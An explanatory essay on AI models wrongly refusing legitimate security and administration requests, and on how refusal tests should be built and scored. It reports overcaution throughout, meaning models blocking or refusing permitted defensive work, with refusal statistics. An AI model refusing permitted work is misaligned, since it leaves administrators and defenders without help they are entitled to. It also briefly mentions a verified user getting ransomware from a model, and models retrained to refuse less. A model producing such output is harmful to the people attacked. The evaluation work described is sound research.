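In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes having a fairly ordinary question blocked. In April, Helton asked Claude Code for help finding interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer performs certain actions on code. Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy and linked to a form for the verification program. Anthropic approved Helton a few days later.

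The classifier may have reacted to hooks because, like logon scripts, they run code automatically. An administrator could easily ask a similar question, and a few days is a long time to wait for an answer about settings.

Helton also thought the program let too much through. Helton says the verification "wasn't exactly robust" and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware afterwards, which the approval excluded. This was one user's test of the old single-level program, so it doesn't show how well the current tiers work, but it illustrates why companies need to keep monitoring people they have verified.

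Helton compares the program to the "know your customer" rules, which require banks to check customers' identities, learn their normal activity and examine riskier customers more closely. The comparison is useful, but an AI company often can't see what a user does with a script, whereas a bank can see where the money goes.

Anthropic warns approved users on its help page that permitted work may still be refused or blocked while it refines its safeguards and reduces false positives. The page doesn't discuss Helton's case. The warning is honest, but it includes no error rate or date by which the safeguards should improve.

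Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many other defenders had also met high refusal rates across the leading models. In response to researchers' complaints about GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI trained the model's successor to refuse less. The successor completed 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test. Some safeguards can still apply to organisations with Red access.

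OpenAI has also made a mistake in verifying users. After correcting a technical issue, it removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. OpenAI told them, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption," but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back. A defender who relies on verified access should therefore have another way to do urgent work.

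### Models outside a provider's control

These controls mostly disappear when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the developer can't add a classifier, review the conversations or ban the user. People can also retrain the model to refuse less. In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) warn that intruders could use a model already installed on a victim's machine. They found that one such model readily wrote ordinary administration code.

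Open-weight models can sometimes be controlled, though, because many people use them through hosting services, which can run their own classifiers and close accounts. The largest models are also hard to run privately. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. However, a smaller model is enough to write an inventory script.

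The UK AI Security Institute put the strongest open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute still warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The delay gives defenders time to fix flaws that a new model can find, but it does little to limit help with administration scripts, which older models can already write.

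A developer can delay publishing a model's parameters, or try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model before publishing them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the cybersecurity risk.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained with that material, using its own test of how well models exploit real software flaws.

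| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still more than twice as successful as Kimi K3, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Someone who wanted a stronger open-weight model for hacking could also use DeepSeek's.

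The small effect probably has two causes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about attacks. General improvements in coding and long tasks probably also made it better at exploiting flaws. Moonshot hasn't published enough to separate the two causes.

Removing administration knowledge would be much harder. A developer can recognise a guide to exploiting a particular flaw and leave it out of the training data, but administrators and intruders use the same Microsoft PowerShell documentation. The knowledge is also spread across manuals, forum answers and millions of ordinary programs. Even if a developer removed the documentation, a user could paste the relevant page into the conversation, and any model good at programming could work from it.

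Legitimate users would also lose far more. Moonshot advertises K3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic command-line work. A model that didn't know how to list files, start services or connect to another machine would do badly on such tests, and few developers would want to use it. It would also be much less useful to defenders who need scripts to collect logs or install updates.

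A developer could try to remove only the techniques that attackers use most, but administrators use many of them too. Moonshot's test measured the exploitation of software flaws, so the modest drop it found doesn't show whether the model became less helpful for living-off-the-land attacks.

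## Testing for harmful help and for wrongful refusals

Moonshot's test also couldn't show how much the cuts had harmed administrators. Many refusal tests have a similar gap because they contain only harmful requests. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, complains that most safety benchmarks treat a refusal as an unambiguous success.

### Why a one-sided test rewards refusing everything

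Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests three models on 100 malicious and 100 legitimate requests for scripts.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Legitimate requests partly answered | Legitimate requests answered wrongly | Legitimate requests answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
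| Selective | 92 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 78 |

If the test had only malicious requests, the model that refuses everything would get a perfect score despite being useless, and the model that answers everything would win if all the requests were legitimate. The selective model would come second both times, even though it is the only one most companies would want to release.

Averaging the results for malicious and legitimate requests would rank the selective model first, but it wouldn't show which error each model makes. It would also give the two groups equal weight, even though legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones in real use. The selective model's four wrongful refusals in 100 could therefore affect many people.

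### How to build a fair test

The hardest part of building these tests is probably matching the wording of malicious and legitimate requests. If all the malicious requests mention theft and none of the legitimate ones do, a model can pass by reacting to vocabulary. A better test uses pairs of requests that differ in one relevant fact. For example, two people might ask for the same inventory script in nearly the same words, but one mentions an annual audit and the other mentions that a former employer forgot to close their account. The model should help only the person doing the audit.

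The test also needs pairs of requests that are worded differently but have the same right answer. "Payload", for example, can mean the harmful part of an attack, but it is also an ordinary word for data sent to a web service. If a model writes a script to send "data" but refuses to write one to send a "payload", the word probably affected its decision. Pairing identical requests from an administrator and an intruder is pointless, because no model could get both right.

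Several experts, including working administrators, should label each request independently, before they see any model's answer. If the experts can't agree, the request may not have a clear right answer, and the testers should report it separately instead of counting the model's answer as a mistake.

The test should include routine administration as well as security work. A model could handle malware analysis perfectly and still refuse to write logon scripts, which a test made only of security tasks would miss. Real requests are useful because they often include pasted error messages and leave out context.

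The testers then have to score the quality of answers as well as refusals. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a model's usefulness as coverage (the share of requests that get a usable answer) multiplied by quality (how good those answers are). A model that answers 95% of requests and gets 80% of those right is useful for 76% of all requests (0.95 × 0.80). A model that answers every request but gets only 60% right is less useful. For administration scripts, testers can measure quality by running each script on a test machine.

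Partial help needs its own score because half a script is inadequate for an administrator but may contain the part an intruder finds useful. The testers need the written rules to decide whether giving an intruder that part counts as harmful compliance.

### Real requests from a defence competition

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, an early benchmark, measured wrongful refusals with what it called the "false refusal rate". It used artificial tasks in the style of hacking competitions, according to *Defensive Refusal Bias*. Campbell and other researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, wanted to know how models responded to real requests.

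Researchers analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. Each request was a single message to one of three models. The researchers counted every refusal as wrongful because the students were there to defend.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
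| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With security-sensitive words | 30.5% |
| Without those words | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |

Of the categories with high refusal rates, system hardening is the closest to ordinary administration, because it means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. Log analysis is also routine for administrators, and the models refused none of it.

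Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The paper leaves it unclear whether all three received the same requests, so different requests might explain part of the gap.

### How much the wording explains

The researchers searched the requests for 11 words that often describe attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". They ignored "shell" when it was part of "PowerShell", since administrators routinely use that name. The models refused requests with one of these words 2.72 times as often as requests without one.

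The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the words, and that the models refused about 36 of those and about 255 of the others. Campbell calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data, but it can't explain most of the refusals.

Another result in the paper supports this. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them by how often they ranked a refused request above an answered one, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of the words or a claim of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The researchers concluded that the models were reacting to a request's general resemblance to harmful material, not to a list of forbidden words.

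A user who gets a refusal might therefore change one alarming word and still be refused. For the same reason, a company can't fix the problem just by telling a model to ignore those words.

The groups may also differ in more than wording. A student who writes "exploit" is more likely to want help with an actual exploit, which is a riskier request whatever words it contains. The researchers didn't match individual requests, so the paper's description of the requests without the words as "semantically equivalent" is too strong.

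### The effect of claiming authorization

The models refused requests nearly twice as often when students said they were authorized or on the defending team. Such a claim is weak evidence of intent, so if it caused the increase, the increase was far too large.

To find out, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused requests to remove the claim but keep the technical content, then sent the new versions to the models. The refusal rate for requests that had originally included a claim fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

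This is better evidence than the original comparison because the tasks stayed nearly the same. But judging from the percentages, only about 130 requests included a claim, so the fall represents roughly 11 changed answers. Some of those might have changed anyway, because models often answer the same request differently on another attempt, and the researchers describe rewriting only requests that a model had already refused. A few of the original requests would probably have succeeded if sent again unchanged, but the paper reports no such control.

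The rewriting could also change more than the claim. In the paper's one example, the new version gives a different reason for the request. The student in that example wanted a tool that would try default passwords across a network, which is not plainly defensive. The researchers labelled the request legitimate because it came from the competition, but experts who didn't know that might have disagreed.

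The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both a security-sensitive word and a claim of authorization. The published rates imply there were only about ten such requests. With five refusals out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%.

### Counting refusals by text patterns

The researchers identified refusals by searching the models' answers for certain phrases. These included refusals such as "I'm unable to", but also warnings about misuse such as "could be used for". An answer that gave a complete script could therefore be counted as a refusal if it included such a warning.

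The total also combines outright refusals with vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional. Campbell's article describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, which doesn't match the paper.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and labeled 35% of them as refusals, compared with 50% using the patterns. The two sets of labels matched on 80% of the answers. The researchers concluded that their published rates are upper bounds.

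This may not be right for the overall rate. The figures imply that the patterns wrongly marked about 35 of the 200 answers as refusals and missed about 5 real ones. The missed refusals seem unimportant until we apply the same error rates to the full data, where the patterns had marked only 291 answers as refusals and about 2,100 as help:

- About 35% of the 291 marked refusals would be mistakes, or roughly 100.
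- About 5% of the other 2,100 answers would be missed refusals, also roughly 100.

The errors would nearly cancel out, leaving the overall rate close to 12%. This estimate is rough because it depends on five missed refusals, but it suggests that the overall rate is more reliable than the comparisons between groups. If one group's answers contained more warnings about misuse, as answers about exploits easily could, the patterns would overstate its refusal rate.

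The researchers also used text patterns to sort requests into categories. They gave each request the first category that matched, so a request that mentioned both malware and logs would count as malware analysis. This could be one reason that log analysis had no refusals.

The study is good evidence that models in use in 2024 wrongly refused a noticeable share of real defensive requests. It is weaker evidence about why they refused, and it can't be used to estimate how often current models refuse, because all three models are now several generations old.

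### When a model answers but helps less

In July 2026, Li and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models on defensive work, which involved finding, classifying and repairing security flaws in code. Each pair consisted of an original model and a published version that someone had modified to refuse less. Most of the study used Google's Gemma, with some tests on Alibaba's Qwen.

The researchers gave the models the same code with three kinds of instruction. The first was a neutral request for an ordinary code review, the second added that the user had permission to inspect the code, and the third used professional security terms. This design controls for the task much better than the competition data could.

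The hardest task was writing a patch, or repair, for the code. The table below shows Gemma's results. An answer is usable if it contains a patch that a program can read, and successful if it also passes the final tests for that codebase.

| Code and wording | Tasks | Original: usable | Original: successful | Modified: usable | Modified: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, neutral | 59 | 32 | 2 | 40 | 1 |
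| Java, permission or security terms | 118 | 21 | 0 | 80 | 5 |
| Python, neutral | 71 | 68 | 6 | 61 | 5 |
| C and C++, neutral | 65 | 62 | 7 | 54 | 4 |

With neutral wording, the original model produced slightly more successful patches than the modified model in all three sets, although the numbers are too small to mean much. When the Java instructions mentioned permission or used security terms, the original's share of usable answers fell from 54% to 18%, while the modified model's stayed at 68%.

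This supports the Scale AI finding that a claim of authorization can make a model less helpful, and the evidence is stronger because the code was the same each time. However, some of the unusable answers might have been in the wrong format rather than refusals.

On easier tasks, both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time, so a test that counted only refusals would have found almost no difference. But when asked to name the type of flaw, the original was right 23% of the time with neutral wording and 17.25% of the time when the instructions mentioned permission. The modified version's accuracy stayed between 18% and 19%. An administrator who got a wrong answer from the original would have had no sign that the wording had contributed.

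The original Qwen model, by contrast, became more accurate on the same task when the instructions mentioned permission, going from 12% to 14.5%. Each wording had about 400 examples, so chance could explain some of these smaller changes.

The modified models may also differ from the originals in ways unrelated to refusals. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), a later paper on similar comparisons, describes a study in which reducing refusals greatly improved performance in some model families and worsened it in others. Li and colleagues tested only defensive work, so their results can't show whether a company should make a model refuse less. The results suggest that testers should vary the wording and check the answers, because a model can fail an honest user without refusing.

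### Anthropic's test of its coding agent

AI companies now publish some test results for both harmful help and wrongful refusals in their system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a test of Claude models working as coding agents. The test has 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted requests that are benign or dual-use. Anthropic ran each request ten times on each model, for a total of 1,220 runs per model.

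| Claude model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Sonnet 5 tied for first place in refusing malicious requests but helped legitimate users least, which the results for malicious requests alone would not have shown. Anthropic had found a similar problem when it compared Sonnet 5 with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was much better at refusing malicious requests but also refused more permitted ones. Mythos 5, however, matched Sonnet 5 on malicious requests and helped legitimate users more often, so refusing more malicious requests doesn't have to mean helping less.

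The test is smaller than its 1,220 runs make it seem, because repeating a request shows how consistent a model is but adds no new situations. Mythos 5.1 failed to help in about 10 of its 610 permitted runs, and a single request that failed every time could account for all of them. Even if a model handled 61 randomly chosen requests perfectly, its true error rate could still be nearly 5%. The 0.4 percentage point difference between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 on malicious requests is therefore too small to mean anything.

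The malicious and permitted requests in the test are probably fairly easy to tell apart. Anthropic's examples of malicious requests include creating malware and secret monitoring software, while the permitted ones include scanning a network and analysing the results of a penetration test. None of the examples is routine administration, so a model could score well on the test and still make poor decisions about an inventory script whose only suspicious feature is the user's explanation.

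In another test in the same system card, Anthropic gave the models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer. Opus 5 had the highest refusal rate, 93.75%, compared with 85.71% for Mythos 5.1. But in the coding test, Opus 5 had refused the fewest malicious requests. Its ranking depended on the kind of harm and the tools involved, so one score can't show how cautious a model is in general. The computer test also had no permitted tasks, so we can't tell whether Opus 5 was better at recognizing harmful tasks or more reluctant to help with any task.

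Anthropic has since replaced both models in the card's title. It released their successors on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### OpenAI's completion rates

OpenAI measures how often its models complete advanced cybersecurity requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports the results for four versions:

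| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for verified defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |

These percentages don't measure accuracy, and whether a high score is good depends on who is asking. OpenAI wants approved penetration testers to get help with these requests and most other people to be refused, so 95% and 1.5% can both be the intended result.

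The completion rate also doesn't measure the quality of the help. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed write-ups. A company that chose a model for its security team by completion rate alone could easily choose the wrong one.

The published figures for GPT-6 Astra measure what an agent does on its own initiative during ordinary work, while the completion rate measures whether a model agrees to risky requests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. A model could improve on one of these measures and get worse on the other.

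At release, the public version of Astra would review and patch code but refuse to write programs demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Its completion rate on OpenAI's advanced requests would therefore probably be low, by design. The rate would also vary between users, because OpenAI uses a stricter setting for higher-risk accounts.

OpenAI's percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's either. The gap between Sol's 1.5% and Mythos 5.1's 98.4% doesn't show that OpenAI's model is more restrictive, because OpenAI asked for advanced attack techniques, while Anthropic asked for work that its rules permit. Sol also had its standard safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1 had no additional safeguards. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of runs against harmless servers in the agent benchmark by Jones and colleagues, but that measures something different, because the agents had to judge their targets. A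 fair comparison of the companies would require sending the same requests to the versions available to the same kind of customer.

### Blocks that the model's own score leaves out

Anthropic tested its coding agents without some of the safeguards that customers encounter, such as Fable 5.1's classifier, so an administrator may get less help than the model's score suggests.

Anthropic tested the classifier separately, using a sample of real cybersecurity sessions with two earlier models. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions, which included patching, incident response and managing security settings, all close to many administrators' work. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than the classifiers for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Using real sessions is a strength of the test, but its main weakness is that one language model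 decided which sessions were defensive. Having several experts check at least a sample of those decisions would make the test fairer.

When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model's safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the safeguards were right to stop, so it isn't a wrongful refusal rate. It also covers all sessions, many of which presumably had nothing to do with computers or security, so the rate for people who write scripts all day could be much higher.

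When a safeguard blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces. That answer may be worse than Fable 5.1's would have been, but a test that counted only refusals would record no problem.

Scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, give some idea of how much safeguards hinder legitimate work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores should come mostly from the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's own results show a gap of 5.1 percentage points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

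The safeguards may have interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, because the older model could have completed some of them. If it completed half of the interrupted tasks that the newer model would have solved, a loss of that size would mean the safeguards interrupted about 10% of the tasks. Some of the gap could also be ordinary variation between runs. Terminal-Bench has no malicious requests, so it can't show whether the safeguards prevented enough harm to justify this loss, but its tasks are closer to an administrator's daily work than the requests in most refusal tests.
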